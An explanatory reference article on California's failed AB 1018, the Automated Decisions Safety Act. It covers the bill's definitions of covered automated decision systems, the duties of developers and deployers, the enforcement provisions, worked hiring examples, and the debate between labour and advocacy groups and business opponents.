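# California's AB 1018, the Automated Decisions Safety Act

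## What was AB 1018, and which automated systems did it cover?

AB 1018, the Automated Decisions Safety Act, was a California bill to regulate software that scores, classifies or recommends people in decisions about their jobs, homes, medical care, credit and similar matters. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the State Assembly (the lower house), introduced it on 20 February 2025. The Assembly passed it that June, but the Senate never held a floor vote on it. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists it as dead because it missed the deadline at the end of the two-year session in August 2026.

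Legislators amended AB 1018 seven times. Unless another date is given, "the bill" means the version of 5 September 2025. That was the last version of 2025, and it was much broader than the two from August 2026.

An automated decision system, or ADS, takes in data and returns a simple output that a decision-maker can act on, such as a number, a category, or a yes or no. Many of these systems learn from past records, and problems often originate in those records. *AB 1018* (2025), the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a system that American health care providers used to identify high-risk patients. Obermeyer and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2019, found that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients who were equally at risk. Its designers had set it to predict what a patient's care would cost, as a proxy for how much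 care the patient needed. The health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so their predicted costs, and therefore their risk scores, were lower. This bias could arise without anyone intending it, and a patient who saw only the score could not have detected it.

Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee that published this analysis, so its case for her bill is friendly. But the committee's staff criticised parts of her drafting, and the health care finding comes from a separate source.

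### The two earlier bills

AB 1018 was Bauer-Kahan's third attempt at such a law. She introduced the first, *AB 331* (California Legislature, 2023), on 30 January 2023. It covered "automated decision tools", meaning AI systems specifically developed and marketed, or modified, to make an important decision about a person or to be a "controlling factor" in one. Both the maker and the user of such a tool would have had to write a yearly impact assessment, the first by 1 January 2025, and send it to the state's Civil Rights Department within 60 days. Users would also have had to tell people about the tool and, if it alone made the decision, offer another process on request where technically feasible.

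AB 331 also banned using a tool in a way that resulted in algorithmic discrimination, defined as unjustified differences in treatment or impact by race, sex and other characteristics. An earlier version of the bill let individuals sue over any violation. By 19 April 2023, Bauer-Kahan had limited these suits to discrimination claims, required plaintiffs to prove actual harm, and left other violations to public attorneys.

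Two Assembly policy committees approved AB 331, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills would cost the state, then held it. The bill formally failed on 1 February 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentioned the hold in *AB 2930* (2024) but gave no reason for it.

The second analysis covered AB 331's successor, AB 2930, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on 15 February 2024. It kept most of AB 331's provisions but gave individuals no right to sue, and companies had to hand over their assessments only when the Civil Rights Department asked. Microsoft and Workday, a maker of personnel software, supported it. Much of the argument was over the phrase "controlling factor". A coalition that included the advocacy group TechEquity and the service workers' union SEIU California objected that a company could escape the law by having a human rubber-stamp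 whatever the software recommended. Bauer-Kahan changed the phrase to "substantial factor", which the final version defined as an element "capable of altering the outcome of the process". She did not want the bill to cover algorithms too minor to change a result.

AB 2930 got further than AB 331 and reached the Senate floor, but by then it covered fewer fields. The April 2024 version had covered employment, housing, education, health care, voting and criminal justice. The final version covered only employment, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection confirmed a year later. The bill ended on the Senate's inactive file, the list of bills that have reached the floor but are not being voted on. The committee again gave no reason.

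In AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan restored the wide list of fields. She kept the distinction between makers and users, the notices to individuals, enforcement by public bodies and a civil penalty of up to $25,000. She dropped the term "substantial factor" and required only that a system "make or facilitate" a decision.

AB 1018 also changed how discrimination was handled. AB 2930 required companies to test for *unlawful* discrimination, which in effect meant writing a legal opinion about their own liability. AB 1018 instead required factual findings on whether the maker intended the system to treat groups differently (disparate treatment) and whether the system was likely to affect them differently (disparate impact). It dropped the outright ban on discriminatory tools and relied on existing civil rights law, with the new documents as evidence. It also added independent audits, which the committee's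 staff called "substantial but controversial".

### How the definitions fitted together

The bill's duties of assessment, notice, correction and appeal applied only to a "covered ADS", meaning a system that met several criteria.

To be covered, a system first had to be an automated decision system (ADS). The bill's text, as reproduced by the news organisation CalMatters in *AB 1018* (2026), defines an ADS as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence that issues a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, assists or replaces human discretion, and materially affects people. The wording is almost unchanged from an existing state law that required California's Department of Technology to list the high-risk systems in state agencies. The definition covers much more than most people would call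 AI, since "data analytics" can be ordinary arithmetic. Because it includes systems that only "assist" human discretion, a system can still be an ADS when a human makes the final decision.

A list of exclusions followed:

- spam filters, firewalls and antivirus software
- tools for identity verification or access management
- tools for checking whether a document is valid or authentic
- calculators, databases, datasets, spreadsheets and other compilations of data or information

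Spreadsheets and document checkers joined the list only in September 2025.

The next test, also added in September, was profiling. A system profiled a person if it received their personal information as input and issued a simplified output in order to evaluate them or predict outcomes specific to them. A covered ADS was an ADS that a deployer used, or that someone had designed for a deployer, to profile a person in order to make or facilitate a consequential decision. These definitions were circular, because the bill defined "profile" as a way of using a covered ADS and "covered ADS" as a system for profiling. The conditions about input and output were the substance of the test, and a court would presumably have read it that way. The test excluded systems that did not evaluate or make predictions about individuals, such as one that forecast a whole city's demand for housing.

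A generative AI system was not a covered ADS if it was "not intended or advertised to make or facilitate a consequential decision." The bill defined generative AI as AI that can produce synthetic text, images, video or audio resembling its training data. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *AB 1018* (2025), listed the exception first among the changes that narrowed the bill that September.

A developer was any person, company, or state or local agency that designed, coded, substantially modified or otherwise produced an ADS that made or facilitated a consequential decision. A deployer was any person, company or agency that used a covered ADS for such a decision, directly or through a contractor. A firm that sold a tenant-scoring product would be a developer and a landlord who bought it would be a deployer, while a bank that built its own lending model would be both. Fine-tuning a purchased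 system (adjusting it with additional data) did not by itself count as a substantial modification. The "subject" was the person the decision was about.

### Sixteen kinds of decision

A decision was consequential if it materially affected the cost, terms, quality or accessibility of something in one of sixteen areas.

| Group | Areas in the September 2025 text |
|---|---|
| Work and education | Employment-related decisions; education and vocational training, including admissions, discipline, financial aid, exam proctoring and the detection of cheating |
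| Home and everyday services | Housing and lodging, including home appraisals and rental subsidies; essential utilities, including transportation and trash collection; internet and telecommunications access; places of public accommodation |
| Health and family | Health care and health insurance; family planning, adoption, reproductive services and child protection assessments |
| Money | Financial services; insurance |
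| Law and government | Criminal justice (pretrial release, sentencing and alternatives to incarceration); legal services; private arbitration; mediation; elections; government benefits, services and penalties |

Some of these entries were broader than their names suggest. "Employment-related" included hiring, firing, work schedules, task assignment, productivity requirements and workplace safety, so it covered software that manages existing staff as well as software that screens applicants. The elections entry included redistricting and the distribution of voting information, though it is hard to picture a system in either area that profiles a person to make a decision about them.

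The bill also exempted systems built solely for cybersecurity or for operating aircraft in the national airspace. Using a consumer credit score to inform a decision did not by itself create any obligation.

### Three cases near the boundary

AB 1018 clearly covered tools that score résumés. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018* (2025) quoted Reuters on a tool that Amazon's engineers had been building since 2014, which gave job applicants between one and five stars. It learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and by 2015 the company had realised that it was not rating candidates for technical posts in a gender-neutral way. Such a tool is a covered ADS because it uses personal information to score an applicant, and the employer uses that score in hiring. It is covered even if a recruiter reads every résumé afterwards, because a system only has to facilitate the decision.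 Under one exception, a deployer did not have to give notice *after* the decision if the system sorted résumés by "bona fide occupational qualifications", a phrase the bill left undefined, but the system was still a covered ADS and the other duties still applied.

Spreadsheets are harder to classify. The State Water Board called the definition of an ADS vague and warned that it could cover Excel workbooks, at a likely cost of millions of dollars a year. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reproduced these comments from the review by the Senate Appropriations Committee, which voted on 29 August 2025. The amendment excluding spreadsheets came a week later. It clearly excludes a plain table of applicants and their details. It is less clear whether it excludes a landlord's workbook with a formula that weighs income, debts and past evictions and returns a rating from 1 to 10. Read literally, the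 word "spreadsheet" excludes the workbook. But the list of exclusions ends with "other compilation of data or information", which suggests that the drafters had stores of data in mind, and a scoring formula is close to the core of what the bill meant by an ADS.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had made a similar distinction for tenant screening in April 2025. It wrote that the bill did not cover gathering background information on a renter, but generally covered running that information through an algorithm to get a score or a yes-or-no recommendation. By that reasoning, the bill should cover the landlord's formula, but the later amendment gave the landlord a decent argument that it did not.

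A manager might paste an applicant's résumé into a general chatbot and ask whether to hire her. If nobody intended or advertised the chatbot for such decisions, the generative AI exception applies and the applicant gets none of the bill's protections, even though using personal information to produce a recommendation about one person looks like profiling. The exception would not cover a recruiting assistant that a vendor builds on the same model and sells for screening.

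The bill did not specify whose intention counts. An employer that instructs all its managers to screen applicants with the chatbot clearly intends that use, even if the chatbot's maker does not. The last version of the text, which the legislative tracking service GovBuddy printed in *AB 1018* (2026), reworded the exception to refer to use "by a deployer to profile a natural person" but still did not specify this. This seems to me the most serious gap in the definitions, because applicants are least likely to find out about informal use.

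### What California law already required

Other California laws already apply to automated decisions. The Unruh Civil Rights Act guarantees equal treatment in business establishments, and the Fair Employment and Housing Act prohibits discrimination in jobs and housing. Both apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. The state's Civil Rights Council added employment rules, in force from 1 October 2025, that spell out how the ban on job discrimination applies to automated systems. The California Privacy Protection Agency also wrote rules on automated decisions under the state's consumer privacy law. These take effect on 1 January 2027 and bind only businesses covered by that law, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. AB 1018 would also have bound state and local agencies.

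Bauer-Kahan named two remaining problems in a statement to the committees. According to the statement, developers were releasing systems with unrepresentative data and flawed designs, and the role of those systems in decisions was "hidden from consumers". Civil rights law lets people sue after the harm, but a rejected tenant who does not know that an algorithm scored her has little reason to suspect that one harmed her. The Unruh Act also reaches only intentional discrimination, although evidence of unequal effects can help prove intent. The complaint about secrecy was stronger in early 2025 than it will be once the privacy agency's rules apply. The employment rules do less to weaken the complaint about testing, since they clarify what counts as discrimination and cover only one of the bill's sixteen areas.

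Colorado went further than California by enacting an AI Act in 2024, which required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination but never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which Zweifel-Keegan describes as narrower and which applies from 1 January 2027. The implementing rules were still in draft in late October, when Crenshaw (2026) pressed the business lobby's objections to them in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Under the new law, deployers must give notice in advance, explain an adverse result within 30 days, and offer correction and human review, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. The September 2025 text of AB 1018 offered similar rights after any covered decision, favourable or not, and covered fields missing from Colorado's list, including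 criminal sentencing and elections.

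## What would the bill have required, and how would it have been enforced?

AB 1018 would have required developers to examine their systems before others used them. Deployers would have had to inform the people they made decisions about and reconsider any decisions those people challenged. Public bodies could have sued either group. The developers' duties would have come first, with the state's Department of Justice expecting enforcement work from 1 January 2026, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The deployers' duties would have begun a year later.

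### What developers had to examine and record

Under the September text, which CalMatters reproduces, a system already in use or on offer before 1 January 2026 would have needed its first impact assessment before 1 January 2027. A newer system would have needed one before its developer used it or offered it to anyone. Developers would have had to repeat the assessment every year for both.

The assessment would have had to describe the system's purpose and list its "developer-approved uses", the settings in which the developer intended it to make or facilitate a consequential decision. For each use, the developer would have had to state how accurate and reliable it expected the system to be, whether it intended any disparate treatment, and whether any disparate impact was reasonably likely. If it expected either, it would also have had to state the conditions under which the disparity would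 arise, whether the disparity was necessary for that use, and whether it had considered alternatives without it.

Suppose a résumé scorer deducts points for gaps in employment. It does not use an applicant's sex, so its developer may intend no disparate treatment. But if women in the applicant pool have more gaps because they took time off to raise children, the scorer is likely to have a disparate impact. The developer would have to document that likely impact and state whether the deduction is necessary to score applicants for this job and whether it had considered a version without the deduction.

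These duties required developers to keep a record, but the bill set no minimum accuracy or maximum disparity. A developer could have truthfully written that it had considered no alternatives and still complied with this part of the bill. Civil rights law would still have applied, however, and if a developer had recorded a likely disparity and then ignored it, that record would have made its conduct harder to defend. The assessment also covered *expected* performance. Deployers did not have to report how a system performed on real people, so even the yearly reassessments could have relied on the developer's own tests.

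From 1 January 2030, the bill would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor to check that they had carried out the assessment properly. The first audit would have been due within six months of the latest assessment, and another "two years after completion of the initial audit". It is unclear whether that meant a single follow-up or one every two years. A developer that missed the deadline for an assessment or an audit could not have used the system, or offered it to potential deployers, until the work was finished. Read literally, this would have blocked new sales but would not have stopped existing customers from using the system. The developer would also have had to try to incorporate the auditor's feedback into later versions and publish a high-level summary of that feedback online.

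The bill did not define independence or set any qualifications for auditors. The Senate Judiciary Committee favoured audits in its analysis and quoted a 2024 report in which a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, called for auditor certification and warned that standards still needed much work. The 2030 start date left a little over four years to write those standards.

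A developer that sold or licensed a system owed the buyer several documents:

- a high-level summary of the latest impact assessment
- instructions for each approved use
- a description of whether and when the buyer could fine-tune the system
- an explanation of the buyer's own duties under the law
- any technical information the buyer needed to meet those duties

Deployers would have needed the technical information because they would have had to tell people which factors weighed most heavily in a decision, and a company that buys someone else's model often can't identify those factors itself.

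The bill would have barred developers from advertising a system to consumers in California as capable of anything that the latest assessment did not support. Many vendors sell these systems to businesses, so the word "consumers" might have excluded much of their marketing from this rule. Developers and deployers would each have had to name at least one employee to oversee compliance and promptly investigate credible problems. They would also have had to keep their records until five years after they stopped offering the system (for developers) or using it (for deployers).

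### What deployers had to tell people

Before making a decision final, a deployer had to give the subject a written notice in plain language. It had to identify the system, its version and its developer, and disclose whether the deployer was using it for an approved purpose. It also had to describe:

- the personal characteristics the system measured and the sources of the subject's information
- any factors known to affect the outcome disproportionately
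- the form of the output and how the deployer would use it
- whether a person would review the output or the decision
- how to correct information, how to appeal and whom to contact

A deployer would have had to give notice before making the final decision, but it could have run the software first. It could have done so by posting a general notice on its website or sending an automatic reply. This would have kept costs down for an employer with thousands of applicants, but applicants can easily miss a notice on a website. Even those who saw it could not have refused the automated assessment, because legislators had removed the bill's earlier right to opt out.

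The bill would also have required the deployer to send a second disclosure directly to the subject within five days after the decision. This would have repeated much of the first, but described what had actually happened, including the system's role and whether any human judgment was involved. The deployer would have had to send it whatever the outcome, even to a tenant who got the apartment. The deployer would also have had to write it in English and any other language it regularly used with subjects, and offer formats accessible to people with disabilities. It could have redacted trade secrets if it told the subject that it had done so and why. Neither notice would have been required in a medical emergency, or where another law already required the deployer to give a substantially similar one.

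The bill would also have let deployers collect, use, retain and share a subject's personal information only when doing so was reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they had collected it, or to another disclosed and compatible purpose. For instance, an employer could not have collected medical histories from applicants for office jobs merely because its software accepted them.

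### Correction and appeal

After the decision, subjects would have had 30 business days to request a correction of wrong information, appeal, or do both. Each request would have needed enough documentation for the deployer to assess it. The deployer would then have had 30 business days to respond to a correction request or review an appeal.

If the deployer concluded that corrected information would have changed the outcome, it had to rectify the decision within 30 days of that conclusion, "if feasible". If this was not feasible, it had to explain why and let the subject ask it to delete their information. If the correction made no difference, the deployer had to tell the subject.

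An appeal was broader because the subject could challenge the outcome even when all the data were right. If the deployer concluded that its decision had been incorrect, it had 30 days to rectify it. Otherwise, it had 30 days to tell the subject that the decision stood and explain why. The appeal clause did not limit the duty to rectify with the words "if feasible", so the duty is hard to apply when someone else now holds the job. The bill did not define "rectify", so it is unclear whether an employer would have had to offer the applicant a job or only consider her for the next vacancy.

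The deployer had to "review" an appeal, but the bill did not require a human to do it. Nothing in the clause stopped a company from using software, perhaps even the system that had produced the original score. Colorado's replacement law does offer human review. Under AB 1018, the disclosure after the decision had to state whether a person had reviewed the *original* output or outcome, but the explanation of a denied appeal did not have to identify who or what had decided it. The deployer also decided appeals against its own decisions, by a standard ("incorrect") that the bill did not define, and the bill gave the subject no further appeal. The right was stronger in one respect than the one in SB 420, a parallel bill by Senator Padilla. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 420, *Automated decision systems* (2025), describes an opportunity to appeal only "where technically feasible",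 a limit that AB 1018 did not have.

### When a deployer took on the developer's duties

A deployer could become responsible for impact assessments and audits if its use of the system directly affected more than 6,000 people in a three-year period and it either received no documentation from the developer during that time or used the system in a way the developer had not approved. It could also become responsible if it substantially modified the system and then either used the modified version on more than 6,000 people in three years or offered it to others.

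Size alone would therefore not have given a deployer additional duties. A hospital group could have assessed a million patients with a purchased system and owed only a deployer's duties if the vendor had sent documentation and the group kept to the approved uses. The documentation condition was weak because it applied only to a deployer that had not received "any" documentation. A vendor that sent one thin manual would have spared its customer the additional duties, though the vendor would still have been in breach.

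An employer that fine-tunes a purchased hiring model on its own past decisions may introduce the same kind of bias that Amazon's engineers found in their résumé tool. But the bill excluded fine-tuning from "substantial modification" and treated any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning as part of the approved use. The employer would have taken on the developer's duties only if its fine-tuning fell outside the approved use and the system affected more than 6,000 people.

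### Exemptions

Besides systems for cybersecurity and for operating aircraft, the bill exempted those whose sole purpose was to:

- detect or respond to fraudulent electronic payments
- detect or respond to physical security incidents, or illegal activity that threatened people's safety
- serve a military or national security purpose, if available only to federal agencies
- handle advertisements

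The words "sole purpose" kept these exemptions fairly narrow. A product that both detected payment fraud and scored borrowers would not qualify.

The advertising exemption seems inconsistent with the case for the bill. In July 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee cited a federal discrimination case against Meta, which settled claims that its algorithms chose who saw housing advertisements partly by race, national origin and sex. By September, the bill would have exempted a system that only selected audiences for housing advertisements.

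The bill would have partly exempted financial firms. Developers subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on how financial institutions use personal information, would have had no developer duties for systems intended for financial services. A bank that built its own lending model would not have had to assess or audit it, but would still have had to give borrowers notices and opportunities for correction and appeal. The bill also would not have applied where federal law pre-empted it.

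### Who could enforce the law

The Attorney General, district attorneys, the Civil Rights Department and some local government lawyers, mainly in places with more than 750,000 people, could have brought civil actions against developers, deployers and auditors. The Labor Commissioner could have done so only for employment decisions. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer or deployer would have remained liable if a contractor failed to perform its duties, except those related to auditing.

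A court could order the defendant to comply, award legal costs and impose a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. In setting the penalty, it could consider the severity, number, duration and wilfulness of the violations and the defendant's wealth. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the opposition, objected in *Vote No on AB 1018* (2025) that the penalties applied "even for errors that cause no actual harm". That is a fair reading, since the bill did not require harm, although a judge could set a low penalty if there was none.

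The bill would also have let the Attorney General request any impact assessment and required that an unredacted copy be provided within 30 days. Each further day of using the system without providing the copy would have been an additional violation, so a ten-day delay could have added up to $250,000 in penalties. Developers could have withheld trade secrets from an auditor if they gave notice and a reason, but not from the Attorney General. The public would have seen much less, because assessments given to the Attorney General would have been exempt from the state's public records law. Handing them over would not have waived trade-secret protection or attorney-client privilege.

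Developers would have had to file an assessment only if the Attorney General asked for it, so enforcement would have depended on officials knowing which developers to investigate. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported that the Civil Rights Department expected to request eight positions, including researchers, analysts and attorneys, at about $2.2 million in the first year. It also reported that the Department of Justice wanted a lawyer, an analyst and a legal secretary for each of three sections, plus $250,000 per section for expert witnesses. These teams would have been small for a law covering sixteen kinds of decision, and they would probably have relied heavily on complaints.

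Individuals could not sue under the new chapter. An applicant who never received a notice could complain to a public body but could not claim the $25,000 herself. She could still sue for discrimination under the Unruh Civil Rights Act or the Fair Employment and Housing Act, where the defendant's compliance with AB 1018 would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the result. A careful assessment could therefore help the company, and a missing one could help the plaintiff, but neither would decide the case. For Unruh claims, the bill added that non-compliance alone would not create a presumption of unlawful intent. Such a presumption would have spared plaintiffs much of the work of proving intent. The bill included no equivalent sentence for claims under the Fair Employment and Housing Act.

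### A hiring example

Suppose that a vendor has sold a résumé scorer since 2025. An employer buys it in January 2027 and uses it on 7,000 applicants over the next three years. On 1 March 2027 it rejects one of them, and she appeals on the last possible day. If everyone else also takes as long as the bill allowed, and public holidays are ignored, the timetable is roughly this:

| Date | Who | What |
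|---|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Vendor | Completes the first impact assessment, then repeats it yearly |
| At the sale in January 2027 | Vendor | Gives the employer the assessment summary, instructions and technical information |
| Before 1 March 2027 | Employer | Gives notice of the system, perhaps on its careers page |
| By 6 March | Employer | Sends the disclosure about the decision, unless the résumé exception applies |
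| By 12 April | Applicant | Appeals, with supporting documents |
| By 24 May | Employer | Reviews the appeal |
| By 23 June | Employer | Rectifies the decision, or explains why it stands |
| From 1 January 2030 | Vendor | Hires an auditor and completes the audit within six months of its latest assessment |

The applicant could wait almost four months for an answer, by which time the employer may well have filled the job.

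The employer screened more than 6,000 people, but it would not have taken on the vendor's duties, because it received the documents and used the scorer as intended. If the vendor had approved the scorer only for office jobs and the employer had used it to screen all 7,000 people for warehouse work, the employer would have needed its own impact assessment and, from 2030, its own auditor.

Whether the applicant receives the disclosure due on 6 March depends on the exception for systems that sort résumés by "bona fide occupational qualifications". This phrase has a narrow meaning in discrimination law. The employment law firm Barrett & Farahany's *What is a Bona Fide Job Requirement?* explains it as an exception that lets employers require a particular gender, age or religion for certain jobs. Under the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's age discrimination rules (EEOC 2013), an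 employer that defends such a requirement on grounds of public safety must prove that the practice serves that goal and that no acceptable alternative would serve it equally well with less discriminatory impact.

Under the technical meaning, AB 1018 would let employers skip the disclosure when they sorted applicants by a trait such as age or sex, but not when they sorted by experience. That would be strange, so the drafters more likely meant genuine job qualifications, such as a nursing licence or five years of experience. But then the exception could cover most résumé scorers. The applicant could still appeal, but she might know of that right only from a notice on the careers page. She would also have to document her objection without an explanation of how the scorer had affected her application.

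Suppose the exception does not apply and the employer fails to send 40 of these disclosures. The bill did not specify how to count violations. The maximum penalty would be $1 million (40 × $25,000) if a court counted each missing disclosure as a violation, but only $25,000 if it counted the whole lapse as one. The range is wider for the notice before the decision, which an employer can give to everyone by posting one web page. If it never posts that page, a court might find one violation or 7,000, for a maximum of either $25,000 or $175 million.

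## Who supported and opposed the bill, and how strong were their arguments?

Between April and September 2025, support for AB 1018 stayed almost level while opposition roughly doubled. For the first committee hearing, on 22 April, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 54 supporters, 22 opponents and 19 organisations with the position "oppose unless amended", meaning that they objected to the bill as written but might accept a changed version. On 8 September, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed 57 supporters and 85 opponents, with two of the opponents listed twice. The September list merged the two kinds of opposition, so not all of the opponents listed rejected the bill outright. Twelve of them were local chambers of commerce.

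### Why unions and advocacy groups supported it

SEIU California and TechEquity Action sponsored the bill and made their case in a coalition letter dated 15 April 2025. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that signed the letter, published it as *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The coalition wanted developers to test systems before anyone used them on the public, and wanted people to receive notice, an explanation and some control over the outcome. It said the need was greater because the federal government was retreating from AI safeguards. According to EPIC's *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems Passes California Assembly* (2025), the coalition had 48 organisations.

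The coalition's evidence was good but not perfect. Its two examples were the health care system that underestimated Black patients' needs and mortgage lending, where it wrote that banks' models were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances. It cited an investigation by The Markup, a news organisation, but the Assembly committee summarised that investigation as finding that Black applicants were 80 per cent more likely to be rejected. The lending example also became less relevant in July, when Bauer-Kahan agreed to exempt financial firms from assessing their own lending systems.

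Among the bill's supporters, the Greenlining Institute's *Comment Letter* stressed the harm to communities of colour from systems untested for bias. The California Professional Firefighters told the Senate Judiciary Committee that software carries its makers' biases and ignores the nuance of individual cases, and they particularly welcomed the audits.

Labour wanted limits on what employers could do with the software, which the consumer and privacy groups did not stress. AB 1018 would have let an employer fire someone based on a score if it gave the required notices and reviewed any appeal. The California Federation of Labor Unions supported AB 1018 but also sponsored a separate workplace bill, SB 947, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Employment* (2026). SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, would bar employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline a worker.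 Where software was the main evaluator, a human would have to corroborate the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), an article on the website of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney.

### Who opposed it

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the largest group of opponents, which included insurers, staffing agencies, the College Board and technology associations such as TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). CalChamber first set out its objections in a letter of 15 April, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), and sent updated letters under the same title in June and August. It argued that discrimination by software was already illegal and that human decisions were often more biased and harder to trace. It also argued that businesses would go back to human judgment if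 the law made software too risky to use. The comparison with humans is fair, but it also supports testing, because an employer can't know that its software is less biased than its managers until someone has measured both.

CCIA signed the June and August letters objecting that the bill was not limited to high-risk systems. Yet CCIA's *California's Legislative Push for Tech Regulation* (2025) wrongly described the bill both as covering systems "designated as 'high-risk'" and as requiring governance programmes.

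In April, hospitals, doctors and banks mostly took the position "oppose unless amended." CalMatters (2025) reported that by September a coalition of hospitals, the health care provider Kaiser Permanente and the medical software company Epic Systems was urging a no vote. The coalition argued that the bill would harm patient care and raise costs. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to the bill's costs outside California, and TechNet ran video advertisements against it. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity told CalMatters that she had never seen so many lobbyists try to kill an AI bill.

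The Business Software Alliance took a more moderate position in *Assembly Bill 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It headed its letter "oppose" but wrote that it would oppose the bill unless legislators made it more workable. It also supported mandatory impact assessments for high-risk systems. Its members include Microsoft and Workday, which had supported AB 2930 a year earlier.

Many of the objections concerned text that legislators later changed:

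| Opponent | Date | Version addressed | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalChamber | 24 June 2025 | 1 May 2025 | Oppose |
| Business Software Alliance | 11 August 2025 | Not stated | Oppose unless amended |
| CalChamber | 13 August 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Oppose |
| Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts | 19 August 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Oppose unless amended |
| Judicial Council | 10 and 12 September 2025 | 5 September 2025 | Oppose unless amended |
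| Orange County Business Council | 24 August 2026 | August 2026 | Oppose |

### Did the definitions catch low-risk tools?

CalChamber objected most to the words "assist" and "facilitate", which extended the bill to software that only informed a human decision. Its June and August letters listed tools the bill might cover: a program that helps a business decide whether to expand, an appointment calendar, a telephone system that routes calls within a medical centre, a tool that randomises patients in a trial, and a climate model. The Assembly committee's staff had conceded in April that the terms were broad and arguably included technologies that posed little threat.

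The profiling test added in September excluded most of these examples from the bill. Climate models and random assignment do not evaluate individuals. A calendar or call router would be covered only if it used personal information to evaluate people or make predictions about them.

Two of CalChamber's other examples are harder to dismiss. One is a camera that checks whether workers are wearing safety gear and refuses entry to those who aren't, and the other is the formula laboratories use to estimate kidney function from a blood test. Both produce a simple result about one person, and someone acts on it. But simple medical tools can still do harm. The Assembly committee described a calculator that estimated whether women could safely give birth vaginally after a caesarean. A 2017 study found that it gave Black and Latino patients lower chances of success than white patients, and doctors performed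 more caesareans on them as a result.

CalChamber proposed to cover only systems that fully replaced human decision-makers. That would have excluded most résumé scorers, because an employer could escape the law by having a recruiter glance at the results. The Business Software Alliance proposed to cover AI systems designed or substantially modified to make consequential decisions, and to count as consequential only decisions that granted or denied a listed benefit, such as a job or a loan. This would have excluded many minor uses, but it might also have excluded tools that their makers described as merely advisory.

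No amendment resolved the disagreement over "assist" and "facilitate". CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2026), a one-page appeal to senators, still called it "Industry's #1 concern".

### Should small businesses have been exempt?

CalChamber wanted to exempt every business with 100 or fewer employees. The Assembly committee replied that a start-up with a few employees could build a widely used system. That is a strong argument for covering small developers, since a company of 20 people could sell tenant scores to thousands of landlords. It is a weaker argument for covering small deployers. The committee pointed out that only deployers whose systems affected more than 6,000 people in three years would need audits, but a small landlord would still have had to provide notices and appeals, starting with the first applicant.

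Exempting small deployers but not small developers would have met much of the concern on both sides. Legislators did not do this, and CalChamber was still objecting to the lack of a size limit in August 2026. But the exemption would not have solved the problem small business owners raised in the Connected Commerce Council's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025). They feared that the makers of their AI tools would raise prices to cover the cost of compliance, which could happen whether or not the customer was exempt.

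Small firms also had reason to worry about penalties. CalChamber compared the bill's maximum of $25,000 per violation with $2,500 under the state's privacy law, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional. It asked that businesses get 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty applied. The September amendments directed courts to consider the defendant's wealth, but no version up to August 2026 gave businesses that correction period.

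### Did it create new standards of discrimination?

CalChamber argued that AB 1018 would have been the first California statute to define "disparate impact", and that its definition was wrong. The bill required only a "differential effect" on a protected group, whereas the state's standard jury instruction for employment cases refers to a "disproportionate adverse effect". A small difference, or one that favoured the group, could therefore count as disparate impact under the bill but not under the jury instruction.

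CalChamber was right about the wording but overstated its consequences. The May text already limited the use of the definitions to internal compliance, risk assessment and documentation, and barred courts from using them to change the standards in civil rights cases. CalChamber acknowledged these limits in June but still warned that a health care provider could be fined because its tool produced different outcomes for different groups. The bill penalised failures to assess, disclose or respond, and set no limit on disparities.

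CalChamber had a stronger argument about the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which generally requires proof of intent. AB 1018 made a defendant's compliance relevant in Unruh Act cases, so a plaintiff might use a paperwork error as evidence of intentional discrimination. The Assembly committee called the clause an "evidentiary truism" that left the law unchanged. The September text reduced the risk by providing that non-compliance alone did not create a presumption of intent.

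The Business Software Alliance wanted developers to test for *unlawful* discrimination instead. Bauer-Kahan had already tried and abandoned that approach in AB 2930.

### Did it duplicate existing rules?

This objection was strongest in finance. A coalition that included the California Credit Union League pointed out that federal law already requires lenders to explain a refusal and let applicants dispute inaccurate information. Bauer-Kahan responded in July with the exemption from developers' duties. The September text also waived AB 1018's notices where another law required substantially similar ones. The bill still gave applicants a right to appeal decisions based on accurate information, which the federal rules the coalition described do not provide.

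CalChamber also feared that the bill would conflict with the state's new employment and privacy rules and with local rules. It asked legislators to bar California's 58 counties and 482 municipalities from writing their own requirements for impact assessments. The Assembly committee saw "virtue in uniformity" if the state standard was strong enough, but Bauer-Kahan never added such a ban. Much of AB 1018 would not have duplicated the employment rules, because it would have required testing in fields they do not cover. For a large employer already subject to both sets of state rules, though, the extra notices would have added costs with less benefit.

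### Were notices and appeals workable at scale?

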